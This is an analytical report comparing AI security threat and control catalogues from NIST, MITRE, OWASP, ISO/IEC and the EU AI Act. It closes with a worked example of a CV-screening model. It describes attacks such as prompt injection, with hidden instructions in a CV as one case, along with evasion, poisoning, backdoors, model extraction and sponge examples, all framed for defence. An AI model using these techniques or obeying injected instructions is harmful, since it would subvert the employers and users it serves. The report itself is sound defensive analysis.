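Even an agency that has implemented the full moderate security baseline, as the overlay assumes, could lack SI-19, the base control for differential privacy, because SI-19 is in NIST's separate privacy baseline. NIST has said that it may revise this assumption, and it asked reviewers for alternatives. A simple improvement would be to name the required base controls in every entry, so that a reader who adopts a single entry knows which other controls it needs.

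### MITRE's SAFE-AI

MITRE had linked AI threats to SP 800-53 before NIST began its overlays. In *SAFE-AI* (April 2025), Kressel, Perrella and colleagues started from ATLAS techniques and added other concerns, including accidents. They wrote it for the people who plan and assess security controls, because NIST had not yet issued guidance on securing AI systems.

SAFE-AI divides a system into four elements: the environment (network, computers and storage), the AI platform (application software, AI software and operating system), the model and the data. At least one element must address each risk, and the advice for a single control often differs between elements. For the agency with the water pumps, least privilege might limit who can edit the readings (data) and who can log in to the server (environment), which NIST's outline covers together in one paragraph.

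Kressel and colleagues also discuss residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. None of the 11 NIST entries has a field for this. Such a field would be most useful for attacks such as evasion, where a manager who sees four controls next to the identifier may assume they solve the problem. SAFE-AI also has more than 30 pages of interview questions and answers for assessors, who may know how to examine a database but not how to question a team about its model.

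Federal agencies follow NIST's seven-step Risk Management Framework. SAFE-AI adds to three of the steps, which are preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. For instance, an agency should bring in AI experts and reconsider how much AI-related risk it will tolerate. Kressel and colleagues consider the other four steps largely unaffected. This seems too optimistic about monitoring, since a model that an agency retrains every month may need a new assessment just as often.

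SAFE-AI takes a blunter approach to private data than SI-19(06). If a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, the organisation must assume the model contains that information and protect the model accordingly. A hospital can apply this rule without choosing ε, by guarding the model as carefully as its patient records. The rule is less useful if the hospital wants to offer the model to the public.

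Agencies can use SAFE-AI now, and it covers both language models and predictive models. However, it is MITRE's own work, not government policy, and it lacks the many ATLAS techniques MITRE has added since April 2025. NIST's overlays will have more official weight and give advice for particular uses.

### The Cyber AI Profile and the state of the overlays

NIST is also preparing a broader document for managers, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as the Cyber AI Profile or IR 8596. It is organised by the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, such as detecting an attack and recovering from it. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. For each outcome, it proposes a priority from 1 to 3 in each of these areas, according to National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile*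 (2026). None of the catalogues in the earlier sections ranks its entries this way. Under the Profile, a company might need an inventory of its models and datasets, and the overlays would supply the controls for keeping one.

NIST released a preliminary draft of the Profile in December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. It held three working sessions in April and May 2026, but in mid-November the project page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as reviewing comments.

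The overlays are further behind. NIST plans five volumes:

| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and method |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| NISTIR 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
| NISTIR 8605D | Using AI agents, alone or in groups |

NIST first hoped to publish a draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the date for the first two volumes to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June. No draft of NISTIR 8605 had appeared by early December 2026, and the January outline was still the newest overlay document on NIST's project page. Agencies therefore have no finished overlay for any kind of AI, including agents. NIST intends to finish all five volumes in 2027 if it has the resources.

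On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition of the taxonomy behind the overlays. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately. Comments are open until December 18. If the final edition renumbers any attacks, NIST will have to update the links in its overlays.

NIST has argued that AI security requires continuous monitoring and updating. In support of this, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in June that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI. The longer list of controls includes CA-07, Continuous Monitoring, so an agency that adopts the list would have to keep monitoring its systems. NIST would have to revise the overlays just as regularly for the agency to know which new attacks to watch for.

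## OWASP's catalogues, ISO/IEC 27090 and the EU AI Act

OWASP and the standards committees add an attack or a control to their catalogues when enough of the experts involved agree that it belongs there, whether or not anyone has published a paper about it.

### Consensus instead of a literature review

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to AI security. According to its *AI Security Overview*, it has more than 170 authors, whom the project selects, and anyone else can suggest changes. The authors revise it continuously in a public repository. A separate OWASP group produces the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), and bases it mainly on a vote among practitioners.

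ISO and IEC work more slowly and formally than OWASP. National standards bodies send experts to a committee that writes a draft, then comment and vote on it. ISO's rules define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, so a few members can still disagree. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022. Germany's standards body took comments on the draft, ISO/IEC (2025), until July 9, 2025. The final draft, ISO/IEC (2026), was ready in March 2026, and the standard was published that October. OWASP released three editions of its Top 10 over the same period.

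ENISA could add an attack only after someone had described it in print. A group of practitioners can add attacks its members have met at work and leave out those that interest researchers but rarely cause trouble. However, outsiders cannot check these decisions. A hospital that doubts ENISA's row on poisoning can look up the references cited there. The AI Exchange and ISO/IEC 27090 also refer to research, but an entry can rest on the group's opinion alone, and the hospital cannot see who disagreed or why.

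Catalogues with many authors can contain mistakes too. In a draft from about 2023, the OWASP AI Exchange advised teams with a generative model to ignore evasion, but it also listed tricking a language model into giving forbidden answers as an example of evasion. Another example, about stickers on stop signs, begins with an attacker tampering with the training data, so it describes a backdoor. The project had marked the text as work in progress and was asking for corrections.

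### The AI Exchange: threats by point of attack

The AI Exchange sorts threats by where the attacker acts. Input threats come through normal use of the model, development-time threats come before release or through a supplier, and the remaining threats are other attacks on the running system.

Model theft therefore appears three times. A competitor who wants the mail provider's spam filter could break into the live server and copy the parameters, take them from an engineer's files, or send the filter thousands of messages and train a copy on its answers. The loss is the same each time, but the provider needs server security against the first attack, protection of its development environment against the second and limits on queries against the third. The OWASP AI Exchange aims to link threats to controls, and it gives this difference in controls as its reason for not sorting threats by impact.

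The current guide also has a matrix that combines point of attack with impact. The table below contains its 15 AI-specific threats. Another three entries cover conventional security.

| What the attack harms | Through normal use | By attacking the running system | During development or through a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's behaviour | Direct prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; evasion | Poisoning of the deployed model | Data poisoning; direct model poisoning; model poisoning by a supplier |
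| Secrecy of training data | Disclosure in output; model inversion and membership inference | None | Data leak |
| Secrecy of the model | Copying it from inputs and outputs | Direct leak | Direct leak |
| Availability | Resource exhaustion | None | None |
| Secrecy of inputs | None | Input leak | None |

Model inversion means reconstructing training data from a model's answers. The empty cell for availability during development is a gap, because an attacker can poison a model just to make it useless, and NIST's taxonomy has an identifier for that attack. The matrix also has no row for tampering with the documents a language model retrieves to answer questions, although the same guide discusses this at length. It lists general threats to the development environment under runtime, which must be a mistake.

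The guide has more than 50 controls, in four categories:

- Manage: extend governance, supplier management and conventional security to models and their data
- Have resilient models: for instance, train on more data or on adversarial examples
- Watch: filter inputs and outputs, limit the rate of queries and monitor use
- Limit: keep less sensitive data and restrict what the model can do

The guide puts general controls, including governance, on one page and the controls for input, development-time and runtime threats on three others. To protect a spam filter from poisoning, a mail provider following the general page would add its training data to the assets that its security programme protects. The development-time page covers checking the quality of the data and training a filter that resists poisoning, and the runtime page covers stopping someone from overwriting the finished filter. This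 layout is easier to use than ENISA's stage columns, which rule out few controls.

The OWASP AI Exchange's "least model privilege" control fills a gap in ENISA's table by restricting what a model can access and do, such as whether a mail assistant can forward messages. The Exchange says the surrounding software must enforce these limits, because an attacker may get the model to ignore any rule that exists only in its instructions.

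The guide has no separate list of vulnerabilities because, as the OWASP AI Exchange explained in its early draft, "a vulnerability occurs when a control is missing". Kawamoto and colleagues filled most of their vulnerability column on the same principle, so the Exchange loses little by omitting the column. It does lose entries such as ENISA's "use of uncontrolled data", which describe the system itself.

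To choose controls, a team first works out which threats apply. If its training data is public, for example, it can skip threats to the data's secrecy. The team then decides which threats are its own responsibility and which are a supplier's, asks the supplier for evidence, selects controls and accepts the remaining risk. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that many of its controls are expensive and that changes to training can have side effects. The team still has to estimate for itself how much risk each control would remove.

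### The Top 10 for LLM Applications

The first Top 10 for LLM Applications came out in 2023. The current edition, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), dates from August 3, 2026. OWASP published a separate list for AI agents in December 2025. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's review of the new edition, gives the ranks in both editions:

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Meaning |
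|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model act against its developer's intentions |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | An outside component is unsafe |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone has tampered with the data or the model |
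| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Use without limits runs up costs or lets someone copy the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A wrong answer looks credible enough to act on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users can extract hidden instructions or other hidden material |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The store of documents that the model searches is insecure |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output too readily |

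Invicti calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest on the list, but unbounded consumption rose four places and excessive agency only three.

Earlier editions rested on judgement alone. For 2026, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, as its co-chair Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs (2026). Automatic classifiers read the records and found 6,639, or 86%, detailed enough to sort. The vote counts for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter:

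result = ¾ · vote + ¼ · incidents

Rankings based on the practitioner vote and on incident data differ most for prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not be in the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote despite ranking near the top in the incident data.

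These figures make it unlikely that OWASP simply averaged ranks. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and at best 11th in the incident data, so it would score at least ¾ · 1 + ¼ · 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti reports full agreement, would score 2 if it ranked second in both, which would put it first overall. OWASP may have averaged a finer measure than rank, such as each risk's share of the votes, or adjusted the order by judgement.

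OWASP explains the low count for prompt injection as a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Invicti goes further and concludes that low counts mean the defences work. But the counts would also be low if attackers rarely used prompt injection, if victims did not notice it, or if vulnerability databases, which mostly record flaws in particular products, were a poor place to look for it. OWASP's explanation may well be right, but it leaves the top entry untested by the data that OWASP introduced as a check, since it is hard to say what count would have moved prompt injection down if a low one did not.

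The new method is still an improvement because readers can now see where opinion and evidence differ. Misinformation rose two places, which gives teams that had treated it as minor a reason to reconsider it. For example, if a model reports a security flaw that does not exist, an engineer may spend hours searching for it.

A ranked list doesn't show the distance between ranks, so first place could be far ahead of second or almost level with it. Ranks are also relative, so an entry can fall without its risk shrinking. Improper output handling fell to last place even though OWASP widened the entry, for example to cover programs that automatically load web links from a model's answer. A company would be mistaken to treat the fall as a reason to relax.

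The order also averages over very different applications. Excessive agency hardly matters for a chatbot that can only answer questions from a public manual, but it may be the main concern for an assistant that can send mail and delete files. Neither the vote nor the incident record reflects what a particular company has connected to its model.

Readers who use only the OWASP LLM Top 10 won't see threats outside its ten entries. Model theft had its own entry until OWASP dropped it in the 2025 edition, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes, and copying a model now comes under unbounded consumption. Evasion of a spam filter has no entry because the filter is usually not a language model. The OWASP AI Exchange describes the Top 10 as a deliberately incomplete awareness tool.

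The ten entries also differ in kind. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a weakness in how someone built the application, and misinformation can occur without an attacker. A team therefore has to sort the list before copying it into the threat column of a risk register. The team can use the new appendix, which links all ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, and gives the version of each. Version numbers can prevent some of the confusion that arises when a catalogue such as ATLAS changes every month.

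OWASP's list may also depend on who votes. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) reports more than 30,000 members, but these are its LinkedIn followers, and hundreds of experts worked on the list. Several of the project's sponsors sell products that protect against the listed risks. As with the companies that contribute to ATLAS, this may affect which risks the list emphasises.

### What ISO/IEC 27090 contains

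ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen threats, all of them deliberate attacks, with about a page on each. Each entry describes the threat, its potential effects on the organisation, and ways to detect and mitigate it. The threats include data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model stealing and prompt injection. Another is output injection, in which a model's output contains an attack on the software that receives it.

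According to IsecT, clause 5 of ISO/IEC 27090 applies ordinary information security to AI systems, clause 6 sets out the types of compromise, and clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with threats and with one another.

Clause 7 covers how controls overlap and conflict. A table with one control beside each threat hides this and gives the impression that a team can add controls one at a time. One control may help against several threats. If a hospital's model returns only a diagnosis and no probability, both membership inference and model extraction become harder. Controls can also conflict. Detailed logs of what doctors ask the model help the hospital notice an attack, but they create another store of patient data to protect, and a rule to delete data quickly makes it harder to keep them. Kawamoto and colleagues also noted such conflicts, but ISO and IEC give the subject its own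 clause.

Annex A maps attacks to both life-cycle stages and assets in one place, while ENISA and AIST do this in separate tables. The mail provider can therefore see which asset data poisoning threatens and at which stage, and make whoever manages that asset responsible for preventing it. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. Annex C covers federated learning, a form of distributed training that ENISA listed as a control and AIST left out.

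ISO/IEC 27090 offers guidance and sets no requirements. A company can therefore follow it but cannot be certified against it, and an auditor has no pass-or-fail criteria to test.

IsecT, a consultancy, criticizes ISO/IEC 27090 for largely disregarding insider threats and accidents such as bugs, design flaws and power failures. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post on IsecT's website, made the same criticism before the standard was published. It also criticized the standard for underrepresenting harm to people outside the organisation that owns the system.

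The complaint about accidents is partly about scope. The title limits the standard to security threats and compromises, and organisations have other standards for reliability and for managing AI in general. Covering every way a system can fail would have further delayed an already slow project. But one control can often address both accidents and attacks. Checking the training data, for instance, can catch an employee's labelling mistakes as well as poisoned reports. OWASP's incident data also gives the complaint some support, since misinformation ranks near the top and often involves no attacker. A company that uses ISO/IEC 27090 as its only list of what can go wrong with AI will therefore miss common problems.

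ISO/IEC 27090's omission of insiders is harder to defend, because an employee who poisons a model is a deliberate attacker and falls within the standard's scope. Much of the advice on poisoning should work whoever the attacker is. But an insider may be the person who runs the data checks, so the company also needs a second person to approve changes to the training data. With AIST's method, a team identifies who supplies each asset, which leads it directly to this problem. A team that uses ISO/IEC 27090 should review the entries again with its own staff and contractors in mind.

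### Article 15 of the AI Act

The catalogues described so far are voluntary. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, legally requires some of the same measures for high-risk AI systems. These include stand-alone systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products that already need safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The mail provider's spam filter would normally fall into neither group.

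Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Its fourth paragraph deals with errors and faults. Its fifth deals with attacks, and requires resilience against outsiders who try to change how a system behaves by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures against five things:

- Data poisoning
- Model poisoning: manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
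- Adversarial examples, or model evasion
- Confidentiality attacks, such as membership inference and model extraction
- Model flaws

The EU AI Act calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" each type of attack. For example, someone could poison the data for a bank's credit-scoring model by planting false repayment records that make certain applicants look reliable. The bank could prevent this by restricting who can edit the records, and detect it by searching for unusual ones. It could respond by stopping automatic approvals, and resolve the problem by removing the false records and retraining the model. Requiring a member of staff to approve large loans would control the damage from false records that nobody found. Many tables cover only prevention and detection, so the later steps are a useful addition.

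The Act does not set a test score or specify a method. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves the bank to decide which measures it needs and to defend that choice. The list does not name prompt injection, but a lawyer could argue that it falls under adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model make a mistake.

The European standard prEN 18282 is meant to fill in the details. It grew out of a work item, registered with CEN by early 2024, that repeats the wording of Article 15 almost exactly, and the draft is built around that wording. The draft has a subclause each for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and divides each subclause into prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Threats to generative models get about a page at the end, without that division. Sponge examples have no heading of their own.

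Under the draft, a provider identifies its assets, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, selects measures, tests them and documents the result. The tests include resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks under stated assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and red-team exercises. The draft also has a clause on acceptance criteria. This is more than ISO/IEC 27090 calls for. But a provider may use other measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies them in its documentation. The draft's practical effect will depend heavily on how strictly the authorities assess those justifications.

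In the draft prEN 18282, a "control" is only a measure that limits the consequences of an attack, because the word comes from the Act's list of five verbs. In ISO/IEC 27005 and most of the catalogues, it means any measure against a risk. The mail provider's auditor would therefore call a firewall that keeps attackers out a control, while prEN 18282 would place it under "prevent".

Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. A provider may choose not to follow it, but must then show compliance another way. The standard has not yet been cited. Its public enquiry closed on July 14, 2026, and publication is not due until January 2027.

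The duties themselves do not apply yet either. Those for stand-alone systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them and took effect on July 27, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the dates now in force:

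| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems under the product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The delay gives the standards committee time to finish, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). If prEN 18282 appears on schedule, the bank will have almost 11 months to apply it before Article 15 covers its credit-scoring model. Without the delay, Article 15 would have applied while the committee was still dealing with comments on its draft.

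### How far OWASP's text reached the standards

The OWASP AI Exchange says it contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and 70 to prEN 18282 through an official liaison with the standards bodies. Rob van der Veer, who founded the Exchange and is its lead editor, also works on ISO/IEC 27090 and is a co-editor in the European committee.

The page counts are for what the Exchange submitted, and the committees must have cut, condensed or rejected a large part of it. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090 had only 46 pages, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2025), and the draft of prEN 18282 has 57, according to DIN (2026).

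Better evidence comes from comparing the texts. Annex B of prEN 18282 recommends three organisational controls, and all three have a close match in the Exchange's draft of about 2023:

| OWASP AI Exchange | CEN-CENELEC |
|---|---|
| Apply AI governance | AI management system |
| Apply professional software engineering practices to the AI lifecycle | Apply software engineering best practice processes in AI development |
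| Apply information security management, with AI attention points | Include AI considerations in the information security management system |

The Exchange's wording is about three years older, and its authors helped draft the standard, so some of the text probably came from OWASP. But the ideas are common enough that two groups could have reached them separately, and other ISO standards cover all three. Annex B is informative, so a provider can ignore it and still comply.

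CEN-CENELEC took its definition of a data poisoning attack, with small changes, from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, which it cites as the source. The OWASP AI Exchange planned to add its research for the European standard to its own guide during 2026. As text continues to move between these documents, it will become harder to tell which one a sentence came from.

Sharing text spares companies from reconciling three sets of terms, and it gave a volunteer project's work a route into European law. But it also makes agreement between the catalogues weaker evidence for the controls they share. If the bank finds the same control in the AI Exchange, ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282, all three entries may reflect the judgement of one overlapping group of experts.

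## Combining the tables and applying them to one system

None of the six catalogues covers everything, so a team protecting a real system has good reason to use several. The team then has to work out which entries refer to the same attack, and carry the links between attacks and controls from one catalogue to another without changing their meaning.

### Threat names side by side

The table below compares eight attacks across the catalogues. "Split" means a catalogue has several entries for the attack, and "merged" means the attack shares an entry with others. The OWASP column uses the AI Exchange. The table compares only six threats for ISO/IEC 27090, so "not compared" does not mean the standard lacks an entry.

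| Attack | ENISA | AIST | ATLAS | NIST taxonomy | OWASP | ISO/IEC 27090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Split: evasion; adversarial examples made with inside knowledge | Evasion attack | Evade AI Model | Split: evasion; black-box evasion | Evasion | Evasion |
| Data poisoning | Merged: poisoning (label modification is separate) | Data poisoning attack | Training Data Poisoning | Split into five | Data poisoning | Data poisoning |
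| Model poisoning | Merged: poisoning | Model poisoning attack | Under the tactic AI Attack Staging | Split into three | Split into three | Model poisoning |
| Triggering a backdoor | Merged: poisoning | Exploitation of a poisoned model | Insert Backdoor Trigger | Merged: backdoor poisoning | Merged: poisoning entries | Not compared |
| Model extraction | Merged: oracle | Model extraction attack | Extract AI Model | Model extraction | Copying a model from inputs and outputs | Model stealing |
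| Membership inference | Merged: oracle | Merged: information leakage attack of training data | Infer Training Data Membership | Membership inference | Merged: with model inversion | Membership inference |
| Sponge examples | Merged: denial of service | Sponge attack | Resource-Intensive Queries | Energy-latency attack | Resource exhaustion | Not compared |
| Prompt injection | Missing | Missing | Split: direct; indirect | Split: prompt injection; indirect prompt injection | Split: direct; indirect | Prompt injection |

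The same term can still mean different things. Kawamoto and colleagues call an evasion attack "targeted" if it works on specific inputs, but they note that other researchers use the word for an attack that produces a specific wrong answer. A burglar who wants a face-recognition lock to mistake their face for anyone else's is making a targeted attack in the AIST sense. In the other sense, the attack is targeted only if the burglar wants to be mistaken for a particular person, such as the building's owner.

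ENISA's "oracle" class is harder to match because it covers these query attacks whatever the attacker hopes to learn. Kawamoto and colleagues divide them into model extraction and leakage of training data. They divide leakage further into four kinds: membership inference, attribute inference (working out a hidden field of a record from the other fields), reconstruction of whole records, and property inference.

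The division matters when a team chooses controls. ENISA lists differential privacy as a control against oracle attacks. If a hospital adds noise during training, it protects its patients' records, but a competitor can still copy the model. To counter this copying, known as extraction, Kawamoto and colleagues cite a different technique based on differential privacy, which adds noise to the model's answers near the decision boundary, where a small change in the input changes the answer. A hospital that reads only ENISA's entry could use either technique and believe it had dealt with both problems.

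A team can therefore translate AIST's names into ENISA's mechanically, but must read each row to translate them back. If a spreadsheet turns "model extraction" into "oracle" and then back into AIST's terms, it returns both extraction and leakage, so controls for patient privacy appear beside model theft.

### How splitting a table creates new links

A row in a full table asserts that a control c helps when a threat t exploits a vulnerability v. If T, V and C are the sets of threats, vulnerabilities and controls, the table is a set R of triples (t, v, c). A team might store it as two shorter lists, one linking threats to vulnerabilities and one linking vulnerabilities to controls:

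P = {(t, v) : (t, v, c) ∈ R for some c}

Q = {(v, c) : (t, v, c) ∈ R for some t}

To recover the table, the team joins the lists wherever they share a vulnerability:

R′ = {(t, v, c) : (t, v) ∈ P and (v, c) ∈ Q}

Every original row survives, but R′ may also contain new ones. Suppose R contains (t₁, v, c₁) and (t₂, v, c₂). Then P contains (t₁, v) and Q contains (v, c₂), so R′ contains (t₁, v, c₂), which nobody asserted. If a vulnerability appears with a different threats and b different controls in n rows, the number of invented links is

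a · b − n

This is zero only if every threat that exploits the vulnerability has all the same controls.

Annex B of ENISA's guide fails this condition. One of its vulnerabilities is that a model's outputs give away too much information about the model, and it appears under five threats:

| Threat | Control |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples made with inside knowledge | Reduce the information in the outputs |
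| Oracle attacks | Reduce the information in the outputs |
| Data disclosure | Train staff in awareness of attacks |
| Model disclosure | Reduce the information in the outputs |
| Compromise of components | Reduce the information in the outputs |

With five threats, two controls and five rows, splitting and rejoining the table adds 5 · 2 − 5 = 5 links that were not in the original. Four of them give awareness training as the control for overly detailed outputs. The fifth gives reducing the outputs as a control for data disclosure, which is sensible. ENISA lists that control for data disclosure, but beside a neighbouring vulnerability, so the row on awareness training may be a mistake. Three other vulnerabilities in the annex add six more such links in total.

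The AIST taxonomy avoids most of this problem because the final letter of codes such as V6.3b identifies the threat. If a team merged V6.3b, V6.3c, V6.3d and V6.3e into V6.3, the merged code would have four threats, 16 controls and 16 rows, and rejoining the lists would add 48 false links. One of these would list reducing training-data leakage as a defence against sponge attacks.

Other information can also belong to a whole row. Kawamoto and colleagues mark input filtering (C6.2) as under-researched against sponge attacks and leakage of training data, but not against evasion. A separate list of controls can't hold that mark correctly, because it depends on the threat. The simplest remedy is to store each row whole, with its own number, and never rebuild it from shorter lists.

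Combining two catalogues that share only the names of threats also pairs controls with vulnerabilities they don't address. Joining ENISA's 11 vulnerabilities for poisoning to the two worked NIST controls that cite data poisoning (least privilege and threat modelling) produces 22 threat-vulnerability-control triples. Least privilege is a good control for poor management of access rights, but the join also pairs it with having too little training data.

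### The row on sponge examples

One row in ENISA's table shows what can go wrong even when nobody has reorganised the table. The threat is denial of service caused by inconsistent data or a sponge example, and ENISA places it at the monitoring stage, when the model is already running. The vulnerability is the use of uncontrolled data, and the control is to control all data that the model uses. In Annex C, ENISA suggests doing this through data sanitisation, RONI, its variant tRONI and human review.

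The row combines two attacks, inconsistent data and sponge examples. Inconsistent data has the wrong format and may crash the model. ENISA's definition of the control includes checking the format, which deals with this attack well. But a sponge example usually has a valid format and passes the check.

The methods in Annex C do little to help. RONI screens examples for the training set, which a spammer's sponge message never enters. It also measures accuracy rather than processing time, which is what a sponge example increases. A person might spot a strange message, but having someone read every message before it reaches the filter would delay the mail more than the attack would.

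These methods probably come from research on poisoning, since six of the seven works that ENISA cites for the control in Annex C are also among its references for poisoning. Annex B links the control to both threats, and Annex C links it to methods without naming a threat. Joining the two annexes therefore produces a recommendation to use RONI against sponge examples, which is an invented link of the kind described above.

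Checking training data makes more sense against the kind of data poisoning in AIST's taxonomy that makes a model waste resources. Even there, the team would have to change RONI to compare running times:

slowdown(z) = time(D + z) − time(D)

Here D is the current training data, z is the suspicious example, and time(·) is how long the resulting model takes to process a fixed set of inputs.

A better row for sponge examples would name a different vulnerability: nothing limits how much computation one input can use. Kawamoto and colleagues supply two suitable controls, which are to monitor and limit resource use (C6.5) and to restrict how often people can use the model (C6.1). If the filter stops after L seconds on any message and accepts at most r messages a second from each account, then m accounts can use at most

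m · r · L

seconds of computing time per second. With L = 0.1 and r = 2, one account can occupy a fifth of a processor. The provider needs both limits, and it also has to make opening thousands of accounts difficult.

### A model that screens job applicants

NIST's outline describes a system that is a good test of the tables. An employer uses a model to scan CVs, predict which candidates will succeed and automate the first round of screening. The model is updated with the results of interviews and hires. Any member of the public can send it a file.

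Suppose that a vendor hosts the model and retrains it every three months on results that the employer supplies. With AIST's list of assets, the employer can record what there is to protect and who controls it:

| Asset | In the screening system | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Original data source and dataset (A1, A2) | Past applicants at other companies, and their records | Vendor |
| Pre-trained model, training program, trained model (A3 to A5) | A public language model, adapted to score CVs | Vendor |
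| System (A6) | Upload page, text extraction, model, shortlist | Employer and vendor |
| Data source and data in operation (A7, A8) | Applicants and their CVs | Applicants |
| Computing environment and organisation (A9) | Servers, recruiters | Employer and vendor |
| Output (A10) | Scores | Employer and vendor |
| Source and dataset for retraining (A11, A12) | Interviews, hires and the records of them | Employer |

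Applicants are the obvious attackers. One might add invisible keywords to a CV to raise its score, which is evasion, or a hidden instruction to recommend them, which is prompt injection. The employer would miss prompt injection if it used only the ENISA or AIST table. NIST's overlay for predictive AI is not enough by itself either, because this model is built on a language model. NIST expects organisations to combine overlays when a system uses several kinds of AI.

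A recruiter could also falsify the hiring results to favour graduates of one university, which would poison the next version of the model. The public model that the vendor started from could contain a backdoor, and an enormous CV could overload the system.

Extraction and membership inference are less pressing because applicants never see their scores. They receive only an invitation or a rejection, perhaps weeks later, which reveals very little about the model. An applicant who attempts evasion therefore has to practise on a substitute model, which Kawamoto and colleagues call a "blind black-box" attack. Query limits barely hinder this attack, so controls on the CV matter more.

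The employer can now go through the controls and remove those it cannot apply:

| Attack | Control | Catalogue | Can the employer apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Add adversarial examples to the training data | ENISA | No, the vendor trains the model |
| Evasion | Detect adversarial examples | ENISA | Not by ENISA's example method, which adds a detector to the network |
| Evasion, prompt injection | Modify inputs | ENISA | Yes, by passing on only the text that a person can see |
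| Evasion | Accept only trusted sources and approved formats, SI-10(05) | NIST | Formats only, because applicants are strangers |
| Evasion | Set quality metrics, SA-15(01) | NIST | Only through the contract |
| Prompt injection | Limit what the model can do | OWASP | Yes, by not letting it reject anyone by itself |
| Data poisoning | Least privilege, AC-06 | NIST | Yes, for the hiring results |
| Data poisoning | Remove suspicious samples | ENISA | Only from its own results |
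| Backdoor | Evaluate the pre-trained model, C3.1 | AIST | Partly, by asking for signatures and training records |
| Sponge examples | Limit resource use, C6.5 | AIST | It can limit file size; the vendor must limit time |
| Membership inference | Train with differential privacy, C4.5e | AIST | No, the vendor trains the model |

The employer can fully implement only three of the 11 controls on its own. Dropping the other eight from the list would not remove the risks they address, so the employer should ask the vendor about each one. NIST similarly assumes that developer testing uses the same methods whether an organisation builds a system or buys it. A buyer can reasonably require those methods in a contract, but may have no way to check that the vendor uses them.

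### Figures that the tables do not supply

The employer still has to decide what to do first. A simple method is to estimate the number of incidents a year (p), the loss from each (h), the share that a control would prevent (e) and the control's yearly cost (k). Then

net benefit = p · h · e − k

remaining loss = p · h · (1 − e)

The figures below are invented, and each row covers only the attack that the control mainly addresses:

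| Control | p | h | e | k | Net benefit | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on only visible text | 40 | €300 | 50% | €2,000 | €4,000 | €6,000 |
| Limit file size | 2 | €1,500 | 90% | €300 | €2,400 | €300 |
| Restrict who can edit hiring results | 0.02 | €200,000 | 60% | €1,000 | €1,400 | €1,600 |
| Keep scores from applicants | 0.05 | €50,000 | 30% | €500 | €250 | €1,750 |

Passing on only visible text ranks first. But if someone falsifies hiring results once in ten years instead of once in fifty, the net benefit of restricting access rises to €11,000, and that control ranks first instead. None of the six catalogues gives the correct frequency, or the losses, costs or success rates, so the employer's ranking depends entirely on information from elsewhere.

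Combining controls makes the loss harder to estimate. If two controls against the same attack prevent shares e₁ and e₂ and fail independently, the remaining loss is p · h · (1 − e₁) · (1 − e₂). Their failures are often not independent, because an applicant who knows how to get past one control may know how to get past the other.

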